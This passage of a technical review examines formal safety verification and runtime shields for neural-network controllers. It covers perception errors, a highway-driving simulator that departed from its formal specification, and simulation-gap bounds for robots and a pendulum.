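That is difficult even for a braking car. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and the detector, which can be wrong by up to a metre, correctly reports a gap of 13.6 metres. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it would be safe even if the gap were 12.6 metres. After a second of full braking, it is moving at 6 m/s with 5.6 metres left, and needs 4.5 metres to stop. But the detector might report a gap of 4.6 metres from the next image. Based on that image alone, the true gap could be as small as 3.6 metres, so the requirement fails although the car is safe.

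In Hunt and colleagues' example, every action, including full braking, has to pass a test. When none passes, a shield with that controller would leave the agent with no permitted action. VSRL avoids this only by assuming that a permitted action always exists.

Using the earlier reading solves this problem. The gap was at least 12.6 metres and the car has covered 8 metres since, so at least 4.6 metres remain, which is enough. Mitsch and Platzer call this method a rolling state estimator. It stores a range of possible true values, updates the range using the model, and narrows it with each new reading. They prove that the monitor still guarantees safety with these narrower ranges, as long as the controller preserves the invariant for every value in them.

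The estimator also catches gradual drift. Suppose an aircraft measures an intruder's constant speed with an error of up to 0.1 and gets readings of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings accepts all three, because none differs from the previous one by more than 0.2. But the first two readings together imply a true speed between 0.45 and 0.55, and the third implies a speed of at least 0.60. No speed fits all three, so the estimator raises an alarm.

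Deriving these monitors takes seconds for simple models and longer for complicated ones. The train monitor that accounts for sensor errors took about 11 seconds to derive and has 206 arithmetic and logical operators. A monitor for robot collision avoidance took about half an hour and has 10,980 operators. In simulations with random sensor errors, the train monitor raised false alarms in about 2% of normal steps.

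VSRL has a controller monitor but no model monitor, so it wouldn't notice if the detector's positions slowly drifted away from the true ones.

### Missed objects

No safety margin helps if the detector misses an obstacle completely. If the probability at the obstacle's centre drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in one image, the obstacle disappears from the detector's list, and the monitor may let the agent drive straight at it.

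A vision system could avoid some of these failures if it accounted for object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when out of sight. Fulton and colleagues list this among the properties that researchers should verify, along with physically plausible motion. They explain that existing tools aren't suited to the task. Tools for hybrid systems can analyze change over time, but mostly in models with few variables. Tools for image networks can handle thousands of pixels, but they don't model how one image follows from another.

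Fulton and colleagues also criticise formal methods for assuming that the designer knows how every vehicle or person in the scene decides what to do and how those actions affect positions and speeds. VSRL still makes both assumptions. In an exploratory experiment, a version of FOSSIL that learned the effects of its own actions found much better constraints than those the designers had derived from their modelling assumptions.

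### Shields that account for perception errors

More recent shields replace the fixed error bound with probabilities. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, a network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. It returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

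This probability is reliable only if the images during operation resemble those used to calibrate the network. But the shield changes where the aircraft goes, and therefore the images its camera records. The paper leaves a guarantee for this case to future work. The problem would be worse during reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. These rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits a state. Since the estimates come from a limited number of labelled images, the shield uses a range for each rate.

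The shield combines these ranges with earlier observations. Suppose an action is safe only on the centre line, and the shield currently puts the probability of being there between 40% and 60%. The network now reports "centre line". It does so 70% to 90% of the time when the aircraft is there, and 20% to 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability is now at least:

```
0.4·0.7 / (0.4·0.7 + 0.6·0.4)  ≈  0.54
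```

With the most favourable values, it would be 0.87. The shield uses the lower number, so it blocks the action if the designer requires at least 0.6.

The resulting guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each permitted action is safe with at least 95% probability, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only `0.95²⁰`, or about 36%.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a taxiing task with error rates from a real perception network. An agent is "stuck" when the shield blocks every action. For each shield, the table shows the setting with the fewest failures over 20 steps:

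| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the current observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Uses earlier observations and single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Uses earlier observations and ranges of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The ranges prevented some failures, but a quarter of the runs still failed. In a separate comparison on other perception data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the shield with ranges failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

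These methods also require a finite list of states and exact knowledge of how actions change them. The taxiing model has only 16 states, and calculating the ranges was already impractical for a model with 82. A car's position and speed are continuous, so they would first need a finite approximation and a proof that it is accurate enough.

Other researchers keep continuous motion and model the camera instead. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates an image from the physical state, so that verification software can analyze the whole loop from state to image to action. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a random input to represent influences such as lighting and weather. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric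 Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates how geometric changes affect an image and derives bounds on the states the system can reach.

If the camera model is a trained network, the proof applies to the real system only if the generated images cover what the real camera would record. This is difficult to check. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), neural network verification generally works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when the environment disturbs them.

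## Highway driving: a simulator that did not match its specification

A simulator can depart from a formal model even when it reports every position and speed exactly. Prebet and colleagues found this with a highway driving case study that Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk wrote as a challenge for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. In the case study, a neural network controls a car that must not hit other cars. The case study provides a written specification, trained agents and a configuration of highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. Prebet and colleagues proved a controller safe according to the specification. When they tried to apply the proof to networks trained in the simulator, they found that the simulator's rules differed from the specification.

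### A leader that may brake at any time

In Fulton and Platzer's cruise control model, the leader drives at a constant speed. Here the other car may pick any acceleration that its engine and brakes allow. Let `xe`, `ve` and `ae` be the position, speed and acceleration of the ego car, the one under the network's control, and `xo`, `vo` and `ao` those of the other car. With braking rates as positive numbers, the model is:

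```
Other  =  ao := *; ?(−Bmax ≤ ao ≤ A)
Ego    =  ae := *; ?(−Bmax ≤ ae ≤ A); te := t;
          if ¬(SafeBack ∨ SafeFront) then Fallback
Limit  =  if a car has stopped and brakes, or drives at V
          and accelerates, set its acceleration to 0
Plant  =  {xe' = ve, ve' = ae, xo' = vo, vo' = ao, t' = 1
           & t ≤ te + T ∧ 0 ≤ ve ≤ V ∧ 0 ≤ vo ≤ V}

(Other; (Ego ∪ ?(t < te + T)); Limit; Plant)*
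```

The ego car's controller runs at least once every `T` seconds, and `te` records when it last ran. The loop may skip the controller if it last ran less than `T` seconds ago, so the other car can change its acceleration several times between the ego car's decisions. If the chosen acceleration fails both safety conditions, the fallback increases the distance to the other car by braking if the ego car is behind and accelerating if it is ahead.

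The ego car's deceleration under full braking is also uncertain. It lies between `Bmin` and `Bmax` and may vary during a run. Prebet and colleagues proved the model safe for all values of these constants. For the case study, they set `Bmin` to 3 or 5 m/s², `Bmax` and `A` to 5 m/s², `T` to one second and the top speed `V` to 40 m/s. Both cars are 5 metres long (`L`).

### How much distance a follower needs

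`SafeBack` applies when the ego car is behind. It compares the points where the two cars would stop in the worst case, when the ego car has its weakest brakes and the leader uses its strongest. Braking is safe if:

```
xe + ve²/(2Bmin) + L  <  xo + vo²/(2Bmax)
```

This condition, together with a current distance of at least `L`, also describes the permitted starting states. For any acceleration above `−Bmin`, the left-hand side changes. If the car brakes so gently that it needs the whole cycle or longer to stop, or doesn't brake at all, it may travel for `T` seconds before it can begin full braking. The condition becomes:

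```
xe + ve²/(2Bmin) + (ae/Bmin + 1)·(veT + aeT²/2) + L  <  xo + vo²/(2Bmax)
```

If gentle braking stops the car before the cycle ends, the car stops at `xe + ve²/(−2ae)`. The train controller that could pick any acceleration lacked this case, so it allowed some unsafe actions.

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s. The table shows how far apart they must be, measured from the same point on each car:

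| Ego car's action for the next second | If it can count on 3 m/s² | If it can count on 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 65 m | 5 m |
| Holding its speed | 95 m | 35 m |
| Accelerating at 5 m/s² | 152 m | 70 m |

The leader can stop in 90 metres, but the ego car may need 150 because its brakes are weaker. That 60-metre difference does not include the distance the ego car travels during its reaction time.

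The proof uses an invariant much like `SafeBack`, except that it replaces `T` with the time left until the next decision. The condition must hold throughout a cycle, and an accelerating car becomes less dangerous as its next chance to brake approaches.

When the ego car is ahead, the danger is that the car behind will hit it. Prebet and colleagues reuse their argument here from the viewpoint of an observer moving at top speed. To this observer, both cars drift backwards, and "stopping" means reaching top speed. An ego car at 30 m/s that accelerates at 5 m/s² drifts back 10 metres before it reaches the top speed of 40 m/s. A car behind it at 35 m/s drifts back only 2.5 metres if it accelerates as hard as it can. The cars must therefore be more than 12.5 metres apart, which is the 7.5-metre difference plus 5 metres for their length.

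Each of the two theorems covers only one other car. With cars both ahead and behind, the ego car might have to brake for one and accelerate for the other, and neither theorem resolves that conflict.

### From an acceleration to three outputs

The verified controller picks a real number as its acceleration. The highway agents instead have a network with three outputs, `y1`, `y2` and `y3`, for braking, idling and accelerating. The car takes the action with the highest output, or the slower action if there is a tie. For a following car, a controller of this form is:

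```
y1 := *; y2 := *; y3 := *;
if y1 is highest:  ae := *; ?(−Bmax ≤ ae ≤ −Bmin)
if y2 is highest:  ae := 0;  ?SafeBack
if y3 is highest:  ae := A;  ?SafeBack
te := t
```

Prebet and colleagues proved this controller safe by refinement rather than from scratch. A program `α` refines a program `β`, written `α ≤ β`, if `β` can reach every state that `α` can reach. Any property that holds after every run of `β` therefore also holds after every run of `α`.

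The refinement is easy to see here. When the new controller brakes, it picks a rate that the original fallback could also have picked. When it idles or accelerates, it picks a value that the original controller could have chosen and that passes `SafeBack`. The outputs `y1`, `y2` and `y3` don't appear in the original model, so in the formal statement that model first sets them to arbitrary values. KeYmaera X checked the refinement between the controllers in about four seconds and extended it to the complete models in three more.

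Feng and colleagues' definition of a compatible environment requires a simulator code for every model action. Refinement also avoids this requirement, since each of the three actions only has to correspond to something the verified controller may do.

The monitor for the three-output controller always permits braking. It permits idling when the inequality above holds with `ae = 0`, and accelerating when it holds with `ae = A`. The formula that ModelPlex first derives also contains the car's acceleration and the clock, which are neither inputs nor outputs of the network. Prebet and colleagues removed them and proved in KeYmaera X that the shorter formula is equivalent under some assumptions about the software around the network, such as that it turns "brake" into actual braking.

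### Checking the whole network before it drives

Instead of shielding a network at runtime, one can check all its actions in advance, as with the toy car. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a general method for this, VerSAILLE. It requires a proof of:

```
for every input:  invariant  →  monitor permits the network's action
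```

The check covers only single decisions made within the invariant, but together with the dL proof it guarantees safety for a trip of any length.

To connect the two proofs, Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network, which they call its nondeterministic mirror. This lets them state "the car is safe with this network" as an ordinary dL formula. The separate check on the network shows that the mirror refines the verified controller within the invariant, so the safety proof carries over. Nobody has to prove the formula in KeYmaera X, which couldn't handle thousands of network weights.

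The check needs a specialised tool because stopping distances depend on the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool, called NCubeV in the highway study, splits the problem into simpler ones and approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear ones so it can use an existing verifier. If this produces a possible counterexample, the tool uses exact arithmetic to determine whether it is real.

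The tool supports networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear near almost any input. NCubeV can therefore extend a counterexample to a region of inputs, then look for others until it has listed them all. Teuber and colleagues had already used the method on an aircraft collision avoidance network, where it proved some scenarios safe and listed the counterexamples in others.

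### Where the simulator departed from the specification

Before checking a network, Prebet and colleagues examined the agents that came with the case study and found that "brake" didn't always mean braking. They discovered further differences during training and testing. Some put the simulated car outside the safety proof. Others kept it within the proof but gave the agent a misleading picture of what can happen on a road:

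| | Specification | Simulator | Within the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake" | Slows the car | Lowers a target speed | No |
| Speeds | 0 to 40 m/s | Occasionally outside this range | No |
| Motion | Continuous | Euler steps | No |
| Ego car's brakes | May be weaker than the maximum | Always at the maximum | Yes |
| Leader | May brake hard at any time | Very rarely brakes hard | Yes |
| Starting states | Any from which a crash is avoidable | Apparently a small subset, plus some outside it | Only if the invariant holds |

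The supplied agents raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a separate controller then moved the car's speed towards the target. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car still speeds up. Prebet and colleagues also point out that "faster" can slow the car down if the new target is still below its current speed.

The monitor always permits braking, so no shield based on it would have prevented this. If a stationary car is ahead and the ego car has its weakest brakes, the ego car needs at most 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s, but 37.5 metres from 15 m/s. The fallback could therefore make a safe situation unsafe, much as swapped action codes did for the train.

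Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to another built-in setting, in which the three actions directly set the acceleration to −5, 0 or 5 m/s², and trained new networks. Their results therefore don't apply to the agents supplied with the case study. The new setting is also easy to misconfigure. It expects a minimum and a maximum acceleration, but accepts a longer list and interpolates between the first two entries. A designer who enters −5, 0 and 5 gets actions between −5 and 0, so the car can never speed up.

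The simulated ego car could always brake at 5 m/s², but the specification allowed for weaker brakes. At 5 m/s², the car stops from 30 m/s in 90 metres, so training in the simulator gives an agent no incentive to leave the 150 metres that weaker brakes might need.

The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was originally developed to study traffic congestion. With this model, the leader hardly ever makes an emergency stop. The formal model may well allow all of the leader's accelerations, in which case this difference doesn't invalidate the proof. But an agent that almost never sees a leader brake hard won't learn to keep enough distance to stop safely when one does.

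**Starting states.** Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator starts its runs from only a few of the states the specification allows, because the verifier later found many other starting states that led to crashes. Some of the simulator's starting states also lay outside the invariant, so the researchers had to reduce the number of cars on the road to find enough suitable ones for their tests.

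Justified Speculative Control uses a model monitor to restrict the agent only while the observed motion fits the model. In early experiments, the motion failed to fit so often that the shield would have been inactive in most of the state space. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the monitor with a check on whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits in that check, because a speed slightly outside the range would otherwise have switched the shield off.

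The relaxed check has the advantage of detecting when a car is already too close to stop, which the original pair of monitors could miss after a disturbance. But it tests only where the car is, not how it got there, so a car that accelerates when commanded to brake passes the check until it has used up its safe distance.

### A network that never crashed until the leader braked

The first network had two layers of 256 units. Prebet and colleagues tested it in 1,000 simulations, all from starting states that satisfied the invariant. They also tested it with a monitor that replaced forbidden actions with braking, and with a shield that picked the network's best remaining action. Then they repeated the tests with a leader that made an emergency stop and an ego car that could brake only at `Bmin`. The cells give the average reward and the share of runs that ended in a crash:

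| Leader | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| Emergency stop | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

The second row shows why the monitor is needed, because the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs even though, according to the model, braking in time would have prevented a crash from any of these starting states. A designer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to use the monitor, since there it lowered the reward by 5% and prevented no crashes.

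With a normal leader, the shielded network earns the same reward as the unprotected one, with the same spread. Replacing forbidden actions with milder ones may not have reduced the reward. In support of this, Prebet and colleagues report that the shielded car idled in 6.3% of time steps and the monitored car never did. But the shield also lifts its restrictions whenever the relaxed check fails, and they don't report how often that happened. This gap weakens the evidence that shielding does not reduce reward.

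NCubeV checked the same network for two cars. After 3.6 hours, it had listed 14,917 regions in which the network could take a forbidden action. Proving a network safe would often take less time than listing every such region.

A forbidden action doesn't always cause a crash, because the leader may not brake as hard as the model allows. Prebet and colleagues looked for actual crashes by starting simulations from inputs in these regions, and found 538 with a normal leader and 3,593 with a leader that made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. The 1,000 test runs had not included situations like these.

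### Training with more emergency stops

Prebet and colleagues trained a second network to see whether a better choice of training situations would help. They made 80% of the starting states satisfy the invariant. In each control cycle, a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop, after which it kept braking, so a given car had about an 80% chance of beginning to brake within ten cycles. To simplify the task, they assumed that the ego car could always brake at 5 m/s². They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 units, because verification time can grow exponentially with its size.

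The second network didn't crash in 1,000 simulations with a braking leader. Its average reward was 16.08, compared with 5.44 for the first network without a shield and 16.47 with one. The comparison is rough because the second network had stronger brakes.

They then checked it for two to five cars. With more cars, a leader can hit the car in front of it and stop faster than its brakes allow, so they added the assumption that each car was driving faster than the one behind it. This excludes the tail of a traffic jam, where drivers most need to brake.

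Even so, NCubeV found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced the following numbers of crashes:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Regions with forbidden actions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes with a normal leader | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes with a braking leader | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 ordinary test runs with a braking leader | 996 | 0 |

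The second network's higher crash counts don't mean it drove worse, because the two checks covered different numbers of cars and different brakes, and a region can be large or tiny. The contrast within the second column matters more. A thousand crash-free runs show that crashes are rare from starting states like those in the test. Prebet and colleagues had drawn these states in much the same way as for training, so the test left out the same kinds of states that training did.

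They conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. The results from their first network support this, but those from the second are less clear evidence. Its training included many emergency stops, yet it still made thousands of mistakes. However, it had only 32 hidden units, and its best version came after 22,000 training steps, or about six hours of driving at one decision per second. Some of its mistakes may therefore be due to limited training or too small a network rather than the simulator.

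### When emergency braking also crashed

The simulations also contradicted the safety theorem that braking is always safe within the invariant. In 181 cases with a normal leader and 40 with a braking one, the ego car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start.

Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's Euler steps, which had also lengthened the braking distance of the simulated train. When they used finer steps, the cars no longer crashed under full braking. In their published example, two cars collide with ten steps per second but not with a hundred. In almost all cases, however, the car still crashed when the network was driving, so numerical error does not explain most of the network's crashes.

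The shield had a perfect record in the 1,000 test runs, but it can do no better than brake, so in the same simulator it would have crashed from these 221 starting points too. Prebet and colleagues write that the monitor and the shield provably avoid crashes. That is true in the model, but the failed model monitor had shown that the simulated cars often moved differently. The safe distances in the test runs were apparently large enough to make up for the difference.

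### Should the model or the simulator change?

Throughout the study, Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and adapted the simulator to it. They question whether it was right to change the network's actions or whether they should have built a different model in KeYmaera X.

The paper justifies this decision by citing the specification, in which "faster" increases the car's speed. But the specification, like the simulator, is only a description of the car. If the physical car had a cruise control that accepted only target speeds, the simulator would be more accurate, and a proof about direct braking would not protect anyone.

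A model of the simulator's original actions would be harder to verify because it would need the target speed as another variable and the speed controller as part of the plant. The stopping distance would then depend on the target speed as well as the current speed. For example, at 30 m/s with a target of 40 m/s, the first "brake" command lowers the target to 35 m/s and the car still accelerates. After the second, it holds its speed, and only the third slows it down. If the agent decides once a second, the car travels more than 60 metres before it starts to slow, and the invariant would have to allow for this distance.

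The shield would also need to read the target speed from the simulator. The supplied agents can observe the presence, positions and speeds of the ego car and the four nearest cars ahead, according to *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues. The target speed is not on this list. An agent that sees only these values can't tell whether its next "brake" will slow the car or speed it up, so changing the actions probably made the task easier to learn as well as easier to verify.

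For the other differences, it is clearer that the simulator should be corrected, because real drivers make emergency stops and real cars move continuously. Changing the formal model to match the simulator's Euler steps or its gently braking drivers would make the proof fit the simulation, but the model would describe real driving less accurately. Where no specification exists, though, a mismatch shows only that the model and the simulator disagree, so someone has to compare both with the physical car.

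### Other answers to the same challenge

In the conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods*, Leuschel and Ishikawa collected five responses to the case study. The other teams mostly used the simulator as they found it, so their results are a useful comparison.

Bombarda and colleagues wrapped the supplied agents in an enforcer written in Asmeta, a toolset for models based on state machines. Its main rule replaces the agent's action with "slower" whenever the car is closer to its leader than the distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for automated driving. For an ego car at speed `v` and a leader at speed `w`, with `T`, `A`, `Bmin` and `Bmax` as before, that distance is:

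```
vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2Bmin) − w²/(2Bmax)
```

Apart from the length of the car, this is the distance that Prebet and colleagues' monitor requires for accelerating. The enforcer also requires it for idling. With both cars at 30 m/s and the weaker brakes, the enforcer would make the ego car slow down at any distance up to 152 metres, whereas the monitor lets it hold its speed at 95 metres or more.

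The team ran 1,200 simulations on roads with one or three lanes. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one crash in 800 runs with it. But 200 of the 210 crashes came from agents whose training had rewarded collisions. On a single lane, the ordinary agent never crashed in its 100 runs without the enforcer.

The one remaining crash happened on a three-lane highway, with an agent trained to crash. The agent could observe only the four nearest cars ahead, and the car in its own lane came into view too late. Fifty more runs with two decisions per second instead of one produced no crash.

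Bombarda and colleagues also noticed that the ego car may need more distance than the 200 metres it can see. With the weaker brakes, an ego car at 40 m/s needs 267 metres to stop, so any leader travelling slower than about 27 m/s is already too close for a guarantee when it comes into view. The formal proof has no such limit, because its controller knows the other car's position at any distance.

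A more cautious version of the enforcer has the opposite problem. It calculates the required distance as if the ego car were driving at top speed and the leader were standing still. With the weaker brakes, that distance is more than 300 metres, so the car had to slow down whenever it saw another car. With the ordinary agent and one decision per second, it covered only about 80 metres in 100 seconds, against 970 metres without the enforcer. With the ordinary rule and a rule for speeding up when the road is clear, it covered 1,440 metres.

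The enforcer's formal guarantee is narrower than the dL proof's. Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove statements such as "if the distance is too small, the next action is 'slower'". These describe the enforcer's output, not the car's motion, so they remain true even if "slower" makes the car accelerate. The good test results suggest that this rarely mattered in ordinary simulated traffic, but the team didn't test a lead car that made emergency stops.

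*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that explores a formal model while the car is driving. The agent ranks its possible actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked one for which the model checker finds no violation before the next check. This keeps the search short enough to run during the simulation. Tran and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions with little loss of driving efficiency.

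Their safety rule requires the time to collision (the time until two cars would meet at their current speeds) to be at least two seconds. Two cars both travelling at 30 m/s would never meet, so a gap of 10 metres satisfies the rule. But if the leader then makes an emergency stop and the ego car can brake at only 3 m/s², avoiding a crash would take a gap of 60 metres. Looking ahead by one cycle doesn't solve this, because the crash may already be unavoidable before the time to collision drops below two seconds. An invariant excludes in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

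Vu, who helped write the case study, had already worked on a shield for a highway agent using ProB, a tool for executing and checking models written in the formal language B. The B model determines which actions are safe in the current state, and the agent chooses among them. The documentation for ProB's *SimB*, the simulator that runs the agent alongside the model, lists three things a designer needs: a formal model for the agent, a mapping between the agent's state and the model's state (as in the train example), and a way to return information to the model.

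*Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) found that adding RSS distances improved the safety of a highway agent. To find weaknesses in both the agent and the shield, SimB runs many simulations and uses statistical tests to estimate how often something goes wrong. This works for agents of any size, including those too large for NCubeV. But the estimates depend on the situations the simulation produces. For example, Prebet and colleagues' second network would have passed a statistical test based on its 1,000 crash-free runs. Their model also describes the continuous motion between decisions, which they say the ProB model does not.

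*On the Road Again (Safely)* (2025) accounts for the road's unpredictability more directly, using a tool called Stark to analyse how well an agent's safety holds up when disturbances affect its environment. This could reveal that an agent depends on the car ahead driving gently or on perfect brakes, provided that the designer thinks to include disturbances that test for this. The results are again statistical, so they can't rule out every crash.

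Some of this research has since moved from highway-env to software for real vehicles. Aoki, who co-authored the online model checking shield, named Autoware as the current target platform in *Practical Applications of Formal Methods to Automotive Systems*, a keynote at the ABZ conference in May 2026. Ishii's work with Autoware showed that researchers still need to check that the software and the model describe the same car.

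## A wheeled robot and a pendulum: measuring the gap between model and simulator

The highway team corrected mismatches in the simulator one by one, but it's hard to find every mismatch this way in a large physics engine. An alternative is to measure how far the simulator departs from the model and design a controller that tolerates the difference. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) introduced simulation-gap functions for this purpose. The paper doesn't use dL or reinforcement learning, but a dL proof could use the kind of bound it provides.

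### A bound for every state and input

Let `f(x, u)` be the state that the model predicts one time step after state `x` under input `u`, and let `g(x, u)` be the state that the simulator returns. A simulation-gap function `γ` has one component for each state variable `i` and satisfies, for all states and inputs:

```
|gᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)|  ≤  γᵢ(x, u)
```

In the train simulator with one-second Euler steps, the train moves 30 metres where the model's train moves 28 or 32, so 2 metres is a valid bound for the position. The speeds agree, so the bound for the speed is zero.

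With such a bound, the simulator behaves like the model plus a disturbance of at most `γ` per step. A controller that works under every such disturbance also works in the simulator. An infinite `γ` also satisfies the definition, so the aim is to find a small one.

The 2024 method builds `γ` as a weighted sum of formulas the user picks, such as the squares of the state variables. If these formulas fit badly, the bound becomes unnecessarily large. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents `γ` with a neural network instead.

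### From finitely many samples to every state

Sangeerth and Jagtap choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance `εx` of a sample, and sample inputs with a corresponding distance `εu`. For each pair of sample state and input, they run the model and the simulator for one step and record the difference. They then solve this problem separately for each state variable:

```
minimise η  such that, at every sample,  |g − f| ≤ γ ≤ η
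```

The first inequality keeps the network's output above the observed gap, and the second keeps it from growing too large. Training penalises violations of both. A bisection search finds the smallest `η` for which the penalty drops to zero.

So far the bound holds only at the samples. To extend it, Sangeerth and Jagtap use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, as `k` did for the slope of the railway track. They limit the network's constant `Lγ` during training and estimate the constants `Lx` and `Lu` of the true gap from data. For every state and input, they then prove:

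```
|g − f|  ≤  γ(x, u) + Lγ·√(εx² + εu²) + Lx·εx + Lu·εu
```

The proof compares an unseen point with the nearest sample. The true gap differs between the two points by at most `Lx·εx + Lu·εu`. At the sample, the network's output bounds the true gap. That output differs between the two points by at most `Lγ` times the distance between them.

The main example is a Mecanum robot, whose wheels let it drive in any direction without turning. The constants of the true gap are about 1, and the distances are 0.01 for states and 0.014 for inputs. The network's constant is limited to 10, and `η` is 0.11 metres in one direction and 0.08 metres in the other. These values give a margin of about 0.20 metres, which is added to the network's output. Of this margin, 0.17 metres comes from the network's constant.

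A constant would have given a tighter bound here than the network. The constant function 0.11 satisfies the same inequalities at every sample and has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the same argument shows that the gap is at most about 0.135 metres everywhere. This is less than the margin alone in the network's bound.

### When the simulator behaves randomly

Simulators such as Gazebo can add random sensor noise and actuator errors, so the same state and input may lead to different results. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) shows how this randomness affects a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. With a controller based on the 2024 gap, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state.

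The 2026 method again uses weighted sums of formulas, and `γ` now bounds the distance between the model's prediction and the simulator's *mean* next state. The team estimates this mean by running the simulator 1,000 times for each pair of state and input. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the variance is at most `M`, the average of `n` runs is off by more than `δ` with probability at most `M/(nδ²)`.

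For the TurtleBot's position, `M` is 0.007. With `δ = 0.05` metres, the failure probability is at most 0.28%. (The paper gives `δ` as 0.01, but its confidence levels and gap sizes fit 0.05.) The method needs a second allowance of the same size for states between the samples. The failure probabilities for all three state variables add up to at most 4.05%, so the confidence is 95.95%.

This figure describes how likely the data collection is to produce a valid bound on the mean, not how likely the robot is to avoid the obstacles. It applies to one pair of state and input at a time, because that is all Chebyshev's inequality covers here. If 1,000 pairs each had an independent 0.28% chance of failing, the chance that none failed would be 6%. The true risk is probably much lower, since 0.05 metres is about 19 standard deviations of the average, but the published proof doesn't establish a bound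 for all pairs at once.

A safe mean also doesn't guarantee that each run is safe. If half the runs pass 30 cm to the left of the planned path and half pass 30 cm to the right, their average follows the path exactly, even if the runs on the right hit an obstacle. A bound on the mean after one step also doesn't directly bound the mean after several. For example, a robot that is equally likely to face directly left or directly right faces straight ahead on average, but its average position doesn't move forward when it drives.

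Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the expected trajectory, and they plan to strengthen it. A bound on the mean is not enough for a shield like that of Feng and colleagues, because every outcome the simulator can produce must be a run of the plant.

### What happened in the simulators

All three papers use SCOTS, a tool that searches for a controller on a finite approximation of the system. The robots had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the pendulum had to stay within a range of angles and speeds. The table compares the bound on position or angle with the furthest that the model can move in one step:

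| System | Length of a step | Furthest move in a step | Bound on the gap | Result without this bound | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot, 2024 | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | 0.07 m | Hit an obstacle | Reached the target |
| Pendulum, 2024 | 0.005 s | 0.0025 rad | 0.0048 rad | Left the range | Stayed in it |
| Mecanum robot, 2025 | 0.3 s | 0.3 m | 0.31 m | Hit an obstacle | Reached the target |
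| Pendulum, 2025 | 0.005 s | 0.00125 rad | Not published | Left the range | Stayed in it |
| TurtleBot, 2026 | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | 0.11 m | 44 collisions in 1,000 runs | No collisions in 1,000 runs |
| Pendulum, 2026 | 0.005 s | 0.0025 rad | 0.012 rad | Left the range | Stayed in it on average |

In the 2026 rows, "without this bound" means that the 2024 bound was used instead. The confidence for the 2026 pendulum is 93.8%, and the paper shows only the average of its 1,000 runs. For the TurtleBot, 1,000 runs without a collision suggest a collision rate below about 0.3%, but only from the one starting state that the team tested.

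Denser sampling made the bounds smaller. For the 2024 pendulum, reducing the distance to the nearest sample from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the bound on the angle from 0.017 to 0.0048 radians. Accounting for the gap shrank the set of states from which the controller could keep the pendulum in its range.

The improvement in the simulators is clear, but the published bounds can't explain it. The 2026 pendulum had to keep its angle between 0 and 0.2 radians. It can move back by at most 0.0025 radians per step, while the bound allows a disturbance of almost 0.012. A disturbance that always pushes the same way would therefore drive it out of its range in about a tenth of a second, whatever the controller does. No controller can withstand every disturbance within the 2024 pendulum's bound either.

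The TurtleBot has the same problem, because the bound allows it to jump 11 centimetres in the time it takes to drive one. About 10 of those centimetres are the allowance for estimating the mean. The papers omit the details of the controller design, so it's unclear how the design accounts for the gap. The simulations are evidence that these controllers work, but not that the guarantee applies to them.

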